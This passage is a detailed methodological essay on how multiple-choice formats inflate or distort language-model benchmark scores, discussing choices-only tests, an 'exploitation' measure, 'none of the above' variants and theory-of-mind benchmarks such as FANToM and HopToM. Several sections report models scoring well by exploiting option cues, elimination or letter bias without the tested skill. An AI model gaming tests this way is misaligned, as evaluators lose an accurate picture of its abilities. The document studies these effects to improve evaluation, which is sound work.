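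Most models gained very little from the answer options alone. Of the 18 that Ovcharov tested on the filtered items, 14 scored within about three points of the accuracy expected from their preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from random guessing, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. An evaluator who compares choices-only accuracy only with 25% can mistake a letter preference for evidence that the options give away the answer.

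The stronger models may have been recognizing real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor has "various" in place of "minor". Anyone who knows the Ukrainian civil code can spot the genuine phrase without the question. Ovcharov found no sign that models had memorized the exam, which is public, but could not rule it out without a frontier model from before its publication. When Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%, no better than chance. The LEXam options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

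### Reasoning before or after the options

Choices-only tests can't show how models use options when they also have the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, studied this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks, mostly of science, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared several orders of presentation:

- the question, then reasoning, then a free answer
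- the question with its options, then reasoning, then a choice
- the question, then reasoning, then the options, then an immediate choice
- the options alone, then reasoning, then a choice

Nearly all models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave free answers. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

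Blind guessing explains some of this. To remove it, Raman and colleagues define a quantity they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy on free answers, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 90% with four options and 60% without them. Then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. Blind guessing alone would have raised the 60% to about 70%, and E is the remaining 20 points.

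E's name is a little loaded, because a model with partial knowledge also gets a positive E when it rules out some options and guesses among the rest, as Frary's students did. Models can also work backwards from the options. To solve 3x + 7 = 22 with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, a model can try each number in turn, which takes less algebra than solving for x. E also rises when a model recognizes the right answer on sight or when the grader rejects a correct free answer.

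The order of presentation made a large difference. If a model had to finish reasoning before it saw the options, its multiple-choice accuracy remained a good proxy for its free-answer accuracy. This works only if the model must then choose at once, with a single letter, which most reasoning models can't do. They start reasoning again when the options appear, and in Raman and colleagues' tests they scored even higher this way than when they saw the options from the start.

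The two-step procedure also has a drawback, because some models gave the right free answer and then picked the wrong letter. Llama 3 8B did this less than 1% of the time, but Qwen2.5 32B did it 67.5% of the time. For a model like Qwen2.5 32B, the final letter is a poor guide to its free answer.

### Whether strict grading explains the gap

Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a program that accepts an answer if it equals the key as a number or simplifies to the same formula. The program can't match paraphrases, and it can also reject a correctly rounded number. It rounds the key to as many decimal places as the model gives, but the published code first turns "3" into "3.0", so it rounds a key of 2.88 to 2.9 and marks "3" as wrong. With answer options, a model that had arrived at 3 would pick 2.88 and be marked correct.

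Raman and colleagues checked how often models gained by rounding, that is, choosing the option nearest to their own wrong answer. Rounding accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gap for these models. It could matter a great deal for some other models, since the share was 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

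A better test has the model choose a lettered option in both conditions, whether it sees the options before or after reasoning. A script can then grade both choices, so the program that grades free-text answers can't explain the difference between the two scores. Raman and colleagues made this comparison for the non-reasoning models, and for Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off in the second step. They gave credit in the reasoning-first condition if either the free answer or the letter was right, and they subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone. All but one model still did better when the options came first. The comparison leaves out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as OpenAI's o3.

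The gap also appears with more forgiving grading. Chandak and colleagues used answer matching, which closely matched human grading. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, still fell by more than 20 points without options. Raman and colleagues' gap of 30 to 40 points is probably inflated by correct answers that their program rejected, but a large gap remains without that error.

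### "None of the above"

If models depend on finding the right answer among the options, removing it should lower their accuracy. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced the right answer. Accuracy fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to the original.

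Tam and colleagues conclude that models cannot reject a whole set of options, but their other results suggest that some of the drop in accuracy occurs because models tend to avoid the phrase "none of the above". GPT-4o mini scored 37.6% when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it read "None options are correct". Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% where the phrase was wrong, partly because the model had just learned to choose it more often. In one experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score also fell on "none of the above" questions, from 61% to 42%.

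Mathematics scores fell much less than scores in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model calculates the answer to a mathematics question before searching the options for it, so it detects when the answer is missing. In business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and one will always look best.

Raman and colleagues added a similar option, worded to make sense in any position and correct for one question in k, where k is the number of options. With the question hidden, adding this option cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time, and their written reasoning often treated the item as a trick question. They were more selective when the question was visible. DeepSeek R1 70B chose the option for only 58% of the questions whose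 correct answer had been removed, but avoided it for 94% of the others.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, automatically replaced a random option, right or wrong, with "none of the above" in six benchmarks. The scores of 18 models fell by 12 points on average. Some questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one, so if the best option is removed, the second best becomes the right answer and "none of the above" is still wrong. Elhady and colleagues left these questions unchanged. They made up about 20% of MMLU.

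### Harder distractors

Better distractors don't reliably stop a model from using the options to find the answer. Raman and colleagues tested models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, which has more and harder options, showing them only the options and correcting their scores for chance. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. But reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU, so better models may cancel out the benefit of harder options.

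Most of Raman and colleagues' models extracted more from MMLU's answer options than from MMLU-Pro's, but Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model extracted more from MMLU-Pro's (34% after correction, against 19% for MMLU). One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra distractors. A model can learn how machine-written options differ from the original ones if it trains on such items, but not if it is seeing them for the first time.

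Replacing distractors can also overcorrect. Ovcharov took correct answers from other questions in the judges' exam and used them as distractors, so that every option was real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is well below chance, so the options still carried information, which a model could use by avoiding whichever option looked best.

### Inferring the missing question

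Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it is not always a flaw when a model picks the right answer without seeing the question. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (a school science test), both with the question and with only the answer options. Every model beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%.

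Balepur and colleagues had models answer with and without written reasoning. With the question present, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With the question hidden, it did so in only 15, and longer reasoning helped very little. Raman and colleagues found that every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model on the options alone. The two results may be compatible, because Raman and colleagues compared different models, while Balepur and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning models may be better at answering without the question because of their training or general ability, and not because they write more before they answer.

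Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC, half from successes and half from failures. In some, the models relied on crude cues. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. For a question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, another model chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

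In other traces, the model used knowledge that the exam is supposed to test. It recalled facts or ruled out options, for example because spiders don't eat grass. In many, it tried to infer the missing question from the options, which takes skill, and then answered it. The inferred question matched the real one in meaning in 83% of the successful traces of this kind and 9% of the failed ones. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

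The match rates don't prove that inferring the question caused the success. A model that had already recognized the right answer could have thought of a question to fit it. Models were also no more likely to succeed overall when they tried to infer the question in their traces, so any benefit would have come from inferring it correctly. A trace also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though these traces passed some basic checks. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. When Balepur and colleagues planted oddities such as duplicate options, the models always mentioned them or changed their answer.

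The prompt had also told the models to use any strategy they liked, so the results show what they can do rather than what they normally do. When the same models could see the question, they mostly mentioned crude cues after solving it. This is some evidence that the leaks matter less in ordinary testing than choices-only scores suggest.

Whether a model's use of the answer options counts as a skill or a trick matters more for judging the model than for judging the test. Inferring the question from the options is clever, but users who ask ordinary questions don't supply options. The distinction does help evaluators decide which items to repair. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, includes prompts for one model to answer from the options and guess the question, and for a second model to judge whether the guess was close enough.

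### What carries over to conversations

None of these benchmarks tests dialogue, so the size of their gaps doesn't apply to it. Many of Raman and colleagues' questions had numbers or formulas as answers, which a model can check by calculation, but in a conversation there is often nothing to calculate.

Recognizing true statements should also help less. An option about Ukrainian law can be true regardless of the conversation, but world knowledge doesn't make Lotus a likelier answer than Roma. The four places listed as options in the dinner question suggest that the answer is a location, but not that the question is about what Ben believes. The wording can still give clues to the answer, as it did in MuTual.

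Elimination and working backwards do carry over once the model has the conversation. Suppose a model has overlooked the change of restaurant. Asked for a free answer, it writes "Lotus" and is right by luck, but it writes "Lotus" again when asked where Owen thinks the dinner will be, which is wrong. If the options include both Lotus and Roma, they can prompt it to look back for where Roma came from. It can then check, for each place, whether Owen was in the room when Maya mentioned it. As in MuTual's suit item, the options show which detail to check.

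A "none of the above" option is hard to add to next-utterance selection, because a conversation usually has a best reply rather than a single correct one. If an evaluator removes "We've moved it to Roma, still at seven" but leaves "Check the address before you set off, Ben", the second reply becomes a reasonable choice. MuTual-plus partly avoids this problem because its annotators wrote the other replies to be wrong in context.

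Wrong choices may also reveal less about a model's mistakes than they seem to. The summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reports that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake. In the entropy question, 3.2 J/K was just the nearest number, and choosing it doesn't show that the model had left out the surroundings. This weakens the case for using distractors to diagnose misunderstandings. A model that picks "Great, see you at Lotus" may have missed the change of restaurant. It may also have registered the change but failed to account for Ben being out of the room, and then picked the friendliest reply. An evaluator can tell these apart by asking the model where the dinner is before showing it the options.

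## The same conversation questions with and without options

A paired-format study can measure the format gap for conversations directly by asking the same models the same questions about the same conversation, once with options and once without. Kim and colleagues did this in 2023 with FANToM. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did it for current models with HopToM, a much harder benchmark.

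### FANToM

FANToM contains 256 conversations, all small talk written by an early OpenAI model. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and the others go on talking about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back without having heard this. For each missed fact of this kind, Kim and colleagues wrote six types of question:

- what the absent character believes, with two options
- the same question as a free answer
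- a list of everyone who could answer a factual question, such as what breed the dog is
- a yes or no for each character on whether they could answer it
- a list of everyone who knows the fact, which the question states
- a yes or no for each character on whether they know it

All six questions require working out who knows the information. In the two-option question, the choices are that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever and that she doesn't know the breed.

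The table gives some of the results for the belief question. Random guessing would score 50% when options are given. GPT-4 appears more than once because Kim and colleagues ran the same named version in June and in October. "Step by step" means the model was prompted to reason before answering. The last column gives the word overlap between the right answer and the free answers that counted as correct.

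| Model | Two options | Free answer | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June | 73.3% | 65.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4, June, step by step | 80.6% | 66.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4, October | 68.4% | 56.1% | 44.6% |
| ChatGPT | 53.5% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 38.4% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Falcon 40B | 54.3% | 24.6% | 33.6% |
| Falcon 40B, step by step | 51.7% | 72.1% | 18.4% |
| Flan-UL2 | 23.0% | 47.6% | 2.9% |

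Most of these models did worse without options, and Kim and colleagues report this as the general pattern. But GPT-4's free-answer score also differed by 9 points between June and October, slightly more than the 8-point difference between formats in June. Two rows show higher scores without options. Falcon, a weak open model, scored higher than GPT-4 on free answers, which suggests that these scores don't reliably measure how well a model understood Kailey.

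The explanation is probably the grading. Kim and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the embedding of each free answer with those of the two options, and counted the answer as correct if

cos(answer, character's view) > cos(answer, full facts)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is higher when they point in similar directions. The model doesn't see the options, but the grader still assigns its answer to one of them. Even an irrelevant answer is closer to one option or the other, so the floor is above zero, whereas for free answers it is usually zero.

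Kim and colleagues noticed that nonsense, such as a string of repeated names, can count as correct because it is closer to the character's view, so they also report word overlap and require a model to do well on both measures. Flan-UL2's overlap of 2.9% suggests that most of its "correct" answers said little. Falcon's overlap fell from 33.6% to 18.4% when it reasoned step by step, so its score of 72.1% is not good evidence of understanding either.

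The method can also mark good answers wrong. "Kailey doesn't know that Linda has a golden retriever" is correct, but it shares most of its words with the wrong option. In another conversation, Gina misses Anna's account of how she stayed motivated during hard workouts, then hears Anna say that music helps. The listed correct answer is that Gina believes Anna used music. A model writing its own answer might reasonably say that Gina doesn't know, and its grade would depend on which option that answer resembled more. Because these errors can raise or lower the free-answer scores, FANToM doesn't reliably measure the size of the format gap.

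The two formats would also have led to different diagnoses of ChatGPT's errors. With options, it scored 53.5%, which looks like guessing. On free answers, it scored 26.2%, far below the 50% expected if the grader chose at random. This suggests that it often attributed facts to characters who had missed them, or at least mentioned those facts.

The lists and yes-or-no questions show a similar effect. When models listed the characters who knew something, they more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did. When they judged each character separately, they said that an informed character didn't know more often than they had when making lists. Scores on the two question types are hard to compare because a list counts as correct only if it names every informed character and no one else. A model that judges each of four characters correctly 90% of the time, independently,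 will get a perfect list only about 66% of the time.

Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. They measured this by counting the sets in which a model got every type of question right. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did so in 26.6% of sets, and people did in 87.5%. These figures exclude the free-answer question, and people had a slightly easier test because they answered only the two-option question and the two lists. The human figure comes from 11 students and 32 sets, so it has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is small compared with the 61-point gap.

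Adding the free-answer question lowered GPT-4's score to 18.4%, so it failed that question in almost a third of the sets where it had passed everything else. The drop was larger for Flan-T5-XL, a small model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on other FANToM conversations. Its share of perfect sets fell from 53.7% to 26.5%. It scored 93.4% with two options, within half a point of the human score, but 63.5% on free answers. Fine-tuning had probably taught it to recognize the style of the right option, though the grader may account for some of the difference here too.

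Current models do much better on free answers about simple beliefs. In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told models short stories in several parts, asked questions after each part, and graded the replies by answer matching. In one story, Leo changes his mind about a toy, but his mother doesn't hear him. Claude Opus 4.7 got every question right in 93.2% of the stories that needed no pictures, compared with 76.1% for people.

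*CoMMET* has no matching multiple-choice version, and at least one of its questions includes options, asking what Leo's mother thinks he wants, "the red race car, or the blue robot?" Models also receive feedback on their answers before the next part. Still, the results make it unlikely that frontier models generally need a list of options to work out what someone has missed.

### HopToM

HopToM asks about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks a cake is. You et al. argue that many such questions are easier than they sound. In the dinner conversation, "Where does Maya think Owen thinks the dinner will be?" has two layers, but one event determines both, because Owen was there when Maya moved the booking. "Where does Maya think Ben thinks the dinner will be?" depends on two events. Maya's own belief comes from moving the booking, but her belief about what Ben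 thinks comes from having mentioned Lotus before he left.

You et al. define a question's effective order as the number of separate events its layers depend on, and they certify a question if every layer depends on a different event. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions meet this standard.

HopToM has 100 stories, ten variants of each of ten plots. Each story has five certified questions, which have one to five layers, and four control questions that allow some shortcut. You et al. wrote each story both as a prose narrative and as a dialogue with stage directions. They compared answer formats only on the 900 questions about the narratives, so the comparison tests social reasoning but not strictly conversation. On the certified questions with open answers, the models' scores on the dialogues were within roughly four points of their scores on the narratives,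 which suggests that the two versions were about equally hard. Nobody knows whether options would help as much with the dialogues.

In the multiple-choice version, the seven options are the right answer, five other states that the story mentions for the same object, and "I don't know", which is never correct. The wrong options can include the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer layers. The last column shows scores after the usual correction for chance.

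| Model | Open answer | Seven options | Seven options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 18% |

Claude usually seems to lose track of who believes what when it answers openly, but seems to have nearly mastered the task when it chooses from options. No other model's performance changed nearly as much. DeepSeek did worse with options, mostly because its score on the control questions fell from 38.8% to 26.0%.

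Blind guessing could account for all of Gemini's gain, since its corrected score almost equals its open score. But the correction may be too large, because a model that writes its own answer can also guess by naming one of the few places in the story. If the open scores include some lucky guesses, the options helped Gemini a little more than the corrected score suggests. Neither assumption about guessing makes much difference for Claude.

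### Which changes in ranking are real

With open answers, the order is GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude. With options, it is Claude, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini, DeepSeek. Four of the six pairs of models change order, but some of those pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.6 points for most scores in the table. The 95% margin for a difference between two models is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This margin is about 4.5 points for GPT-6 Sol's 21.4-point lead over Claude on open answers, and about 3.7 points for Claude's 34.1-point lead with options. The reversal is therefore far outside sampling error.

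On open answers, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude are within 2.2 points of one another, which is less than the margin, so the other three swaps are not established as reversals. The format still had an effect, because adding options separated models that were indistinguishable on open answers, but it did not overturn a known order.

These margins are also too narrow, because the 900 questions are not independent. They come from ten plots, and a model that misreads one variant will probably misread others. Suppose, pessimistically, that the ten variants of a plot provide no more information than one. Then there are only 90 independent questions, and the margins grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The reversal between GPT-6 Sol and Claude would still hold, with margins of about 14 and 12 points. Gemini's 14-point lead over DeepSeek with options would be borderline.

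The same problem affects the significance tests that You and colleagues ran on each model's change between formats. They found that GPT-6 Sol's 2.9-point gain was not significant but DeepSeek's 6.2-point loss was. On the pessimistic assumption, DeepSeek's loss wouldn't be significant either.

### Why Claude gained so much

One possible explanation is that Claude reasoned more when it saw options. You and colleagues did not request extended thinking in their main runs, but a model can still write out steps before its answer. They don't report the prompts for each format or how much the models wrote, so the amount of visible reasoning may have differed between formats.

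Much of the gain from adding options could come from the reasoning they prompt. When You and colleagues told Claude to reason step by step on the certified questions, its open-answer accuracy rose from 35.2% to 59.6%. With options and no such instruction, its accuracy reached 89.2%. If options prompted only as much reasoning as that instruction did, about 30 points of the gain would still need another explanation. Reasoning as full as extended thinking might explain more of the gain. Extended thinking raised the four models' average accuracy on four-layer questions from 20.0% under direct prompting to 60.5%, although the 20.0% figure also includes dialogues.

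For the other models, the gain from reasoning doesn't by itself predict the gain from options. Gemini gained 26 points on the certified questions when told to reason step by step, but only 11 when given options. GPT-6 Sol gained little from either, perhaps because it already reasoned before answering.

The gap could also arise because the grader rejected correct open answers from Claude. You et al. don't describe how they graded these answers. But Claude scored 93% on the one-layer questions with step-by-step reasoning, so the grader must usually have accepted its phrasing there. A grading problem could explain the gap only if Claude worded its answers differently under the direct prompt. Publishing the full outputs in both formats would settle both this and the question about reasoning.

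Elimination is also plausible, because the options narrow the answer to a few places. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation. A model that eliminates options may do only the first. Researchers need access to a model's internals to look for signs of elimination, and they don't have that access for Claude.

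You et al. tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched off. Adding answer options raised Gemma's accuracy from 33% to 45% and Qwen's from 25% to 37%, even though both models favored option A. For each correct answer, they then hid one paragraph at a time from the part of the model producing the answer. If the answer depends on a paragraph, hiding that paragraph makes the answer much less probable.

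Hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered the probability of Gemma's open answers by 16.9 nats on average. Each nat divides the probability by about 2.7, so this is a factor of more than 20 million. With options, hiding the same paragraph lowered the probability by 9.0 nats, or a factor of about 8,000. For Qwen, the drop was 12.5 nats without options and 4.0 with them. Hiding only the line with the correct option lowered the probability by 1.6 to 1.7 nats, so the models used both the story and the options.

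The deciding paragraph was still the most influential one in about three quarters of the correct choices, so the models weren't simply ignoring the story. On five-layer questions, however, Qwen lost only about 1 nat when that paragraph was hidden. You et al. take this as consistent with elimination on the hardest questions.

The smaller drops could have another cause. If the hidden paragraph is where a crate first appears, a model answering freely may have no reason to write "crate", but the multiple-choice options would still include the word. Hiding a paragraph should therefore lower scores less in the multiple-choice format, even if the model reasons about beliefs the same way in both formats. These two models also gained about 12 points from options, so their behavior may not explain a gain of 58.

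### Implied meaning

A question about a belief usually has one right answer, but a remark can have several reasonable interpretations. When Ben says he can walk to dinner from work, he may just be pleased, or he may be hinting that he'll arrive early. Linguists call the study of such meaning in context pragmatics.

Tests of pragmatics often use multiple choice too. Shengguang Wu and colleagues objected to this in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (2024) and proposed open-ended evaluation instead. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) quotes their warning that a model may select the right option and "still fail to respond pragmatically by itself". In the dinner conversation, a model could correctly choose "Owen wants a restaurant that is safe for his sister" as the meaning of his peanut story. But the same model might miss this when writing Maya's reply and say "How awful, I hope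 she's better now! See you all at Lotus."

*Pragmatics beyond humans* also notes that open answers are much harder to interpret consistently. Part of the difficulty is deciding which answers to accept. If a model explains Owen's remark as "he's worried about his sister", the explanation is partly right, but the model may have missed that he wants Maya to act. A grader needs a rule for such partial answers. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by leaving them out or making them distractors.

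The understanding a test requires then depends on the distractors, as in next-utterance selection. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a study of idioms and proverbs, gives models one correct explanation and one incorrect one. To make the incorrect explanations harder to reject, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write them from two prompts. One asked for any plausible but incorrect meaning. The other asked for the correct explanation with one element changed, such as who does something or what they do it to. For "spill the beans", the first prompt might produce "to waste food" and the second "to reveal a talent". A model that knows only that the idiom is about revealing something can reject "to waste food" but not "to reveal a talent".

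*DRInQ* (2026), a test of what speakers imply in conversation, makes the most careful case for using answer options. It changes only the context of a remark and checks whether the model's choice changes accordingly. This is harder with open answers, because their wording can vary for unrelated reasons. Options also make scoring more stable and show which alternative reading a model preferred. But *DRInQ* describes its test as a proxy for the ability to respond appropriately, and as a minimum threshold. It also acknowledges that a fixed list of readings may leave out other reasonable ones.

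Multiple choice therefore has a narrow use. Suppose a change of context should reverse the meaning of a remark. If a model chooses the same reading in both contexts, it has probably failed to account for the change. If it chooses correctly both times, it can tell the two readings apart when they are listed, though it might not have produced the right one without the options.

### From a belief to a reply

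A model can correctly answer a free-response question about a belief and still give an unsuitable reply, because it also has to apply what it has worked out. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

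All three questions have two possible answers, so chance is 50% throughout and the answer format can't explain the differences.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |

The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability, because the main character is always unaware and the correct answer is always no. On the judgment question, the correct answer is always yes, because the character has always acted reasonably. A model that tended to answer no would score well on awareness and badly on judgment, even if it had no trouble applying what it knew. The behavior question is better evidence of a gap between knowing and applying, because it asks the model to choose between two actions,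 so this bias can't affect it in the same way.

In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the box. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbor, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and alert animal control. This was a mistake, because nothing in the story lets the neighbor know about the snake. GPT-4o's reasoning was fairly long but did not address what the neighbor could see.

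A reminder helped much more than a general instruction to reason. When Gu and colleagues repeated the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on behavior rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. Saxena and colleagues' reminder had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Even with Gu and colleagues' reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgment.

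It is tempting to conclude that the models used their own inference about the character once they had it in front of them. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, found that the question alone may do most of the work. They tested Jev, a model that selects from given choices and writes no text, on 200 of *SimpleToM*'s behavior questions:

| What the prompt added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
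| The awareness question, with no answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

Jev scored higher with a reminder than without one, even when the reminder gave the opposite of its own answer. A fixed "No" for every story worked exactly as well as Jev's own answers. So the reminder helped mostly by directing Jev's attention, and there is no sign that working out each character's awareness separately helped. But the awareness question lowered the scores of three of the four other models of this type that Chung and colleagues tested on a mix of *SimpleToM* and similar stories.

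An evaluator who wants to compare a model's answers with its replies should collect the reply first, or in a separate session. Asking "Where does Ben think the dinner will be?" could prompt the model to take Ben's absence into account when it otherwise wouldn't have, which could then affect how it writes Maya's next turn in the same session.

*Position* (2024), by Riemer and colleagues, calls the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt one's own behavior to them "functional theory of mind". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, relates this distinction to a wider "knowing-doing gap" between what models state and how they act. The evidence in *Position* comes from simple games in which two players choose moves and a table gives their payoffs, rather than from conversation. *DialToM*, by Yadav and colleagues, applies the distinction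 to dialogue, but in its functional task the model still picks a continuation from a list.

*EnactToM* (2026) comes closer to real use by having agents carry out tasks together and decide when to communicate and whom to tell. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks, while o3 answered 52.5% correctly and completed 5.0%. None of the seven models completed hard tasks reliably. These gaps probably overstate how hard it is to apply a belief, because a joint task can fail for many other reasons, including poor planning.

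*Position* also reports the opposite pattern in its games, where models played well despite predicting their partners poorly. The same could happen in a conversation. A model might write "We've moved it to Roma, still at seven" because it tends to repeat the latest details, without inferring that Ben missed them. An evaluator could check by changing the story so that Ben is in the room when Maya moves the booking. If the model still tells him about the move as if he didn't know, its first reply was good by luck.

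## When the ranking of models holds and when it changes

In HopToM, adding answer options reversed the ranking of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but this result covers only one pair of models on one unusually hard benchmark. Other researchers have compared answer formats on news questions, exam questions and questions about pictures, and psychologists have compared them in tests of people for decades.

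Whether the order of models survives a change of format depends on how much each model gains from the options. Suppose a model answers a share f of the questions correctly in its own words, and the options rescue a share r of the ones it fails. Its multiple-choice score is then

m = f + (1 − f) × r

Here f is a model's free-generation score, and r is the share of its free-generation failures that it gets right when shown the options, net of questions it gets wrong only when it sees them. If r is the same for every model, weaker models gain more points because they have more failures to correct, but the order can't change. If r differs between models, the order can reverse. For example, a model with f = 60% and r = 40% scores 76% with options, while one with f = 50% and r = 60% scores 80%. In HopToM, r was about 88% for Claude and 7% for GPT-6 Sol.

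### News questions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* provides the clearest case of a stable ranking. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages, each asking for a detail such as a figure or a place. For two weeks in February 2026, they put these questions to six chatbots with web search, always with five answer options. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. They also asked 150 questions from one day in April both with and without options, and had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro grade the free answers. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the six chatbots, but the ranking was the same in both formats whichever model graded the answers.

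Without options, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13, GPT-5 lost 15 and GPT-4o mini lost 22. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini depended more than the others on eliminating options, but the formula supports a simpler explanation, that it failed more questions. If the April scores were close to the February ones, GPT-4o mini corrected about 40% of its failures when given options, and Grok 4 corrected about 70%. Grok 4, the stronger model, apparently also made better use of the options, which would widen its lead and preserve the ranking.

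In February, GPT-5 got a question right by picking the option nearest to its own inexact answer, a pattern Raman and colleagues found in other tests. The question asked for the rate of gun licenses in British Columbia. GPT-5 arrived at about 6.05 per 100 people, or 6,050 per 100,000, and chose the correct option, 6,240 per 100,000.

The identical order is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 850 paired items are combinations of a chatbot and a question, and there were only 150 different questions, so each chatbot's score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 4 points. The top three were within 2 points of one another in February, so if they were still that close in April, they kept the same order partly by luck. Missing data left Gemini 3 Pro with only 100 questions, none of them in Hindi, which had been every chatbot's worst language, so its rank isn't quite comparable with the others'. GPT-4o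 mini's last place is much more certain, because it was 16 points behind the next chatbot in February and its score then fell the most when the options were removed.

### What human examinees show

Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis pooled correlations between people's scores on multiple-choice tests and on tests with written answers. The correlation was 0.92 across 21 studies in which both formats used the same stem (the question without its options) and 0.85 across 35 studies in which the stems differed, according to *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a review of exams in clinical medicine.

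Correlations are highest when the two tests use identical stems, because both require the same knowledge. If one history test covers the French Revolution and another covers the Russian Revolution, a student who studied only the French Revolution will do well on the first and badly on the second, whatever the formats. The review also cites research in which scores correlated almost perfectly across formats when the questions described the same detailed cases, but poorly when the format was the same and the content differed.

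If scores in both formats follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.92, about 13% of pairs of students will still be in the opposite order on the two tests. At a correlation of 0.85, about 18% will.

These figures probably also overstate how well the actual scores agree. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, give Rodriguez's overall correlation as 0.67 before correction. The likely explanation is that 0.92 and 0.85 include a standard correction for measurement error:

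corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

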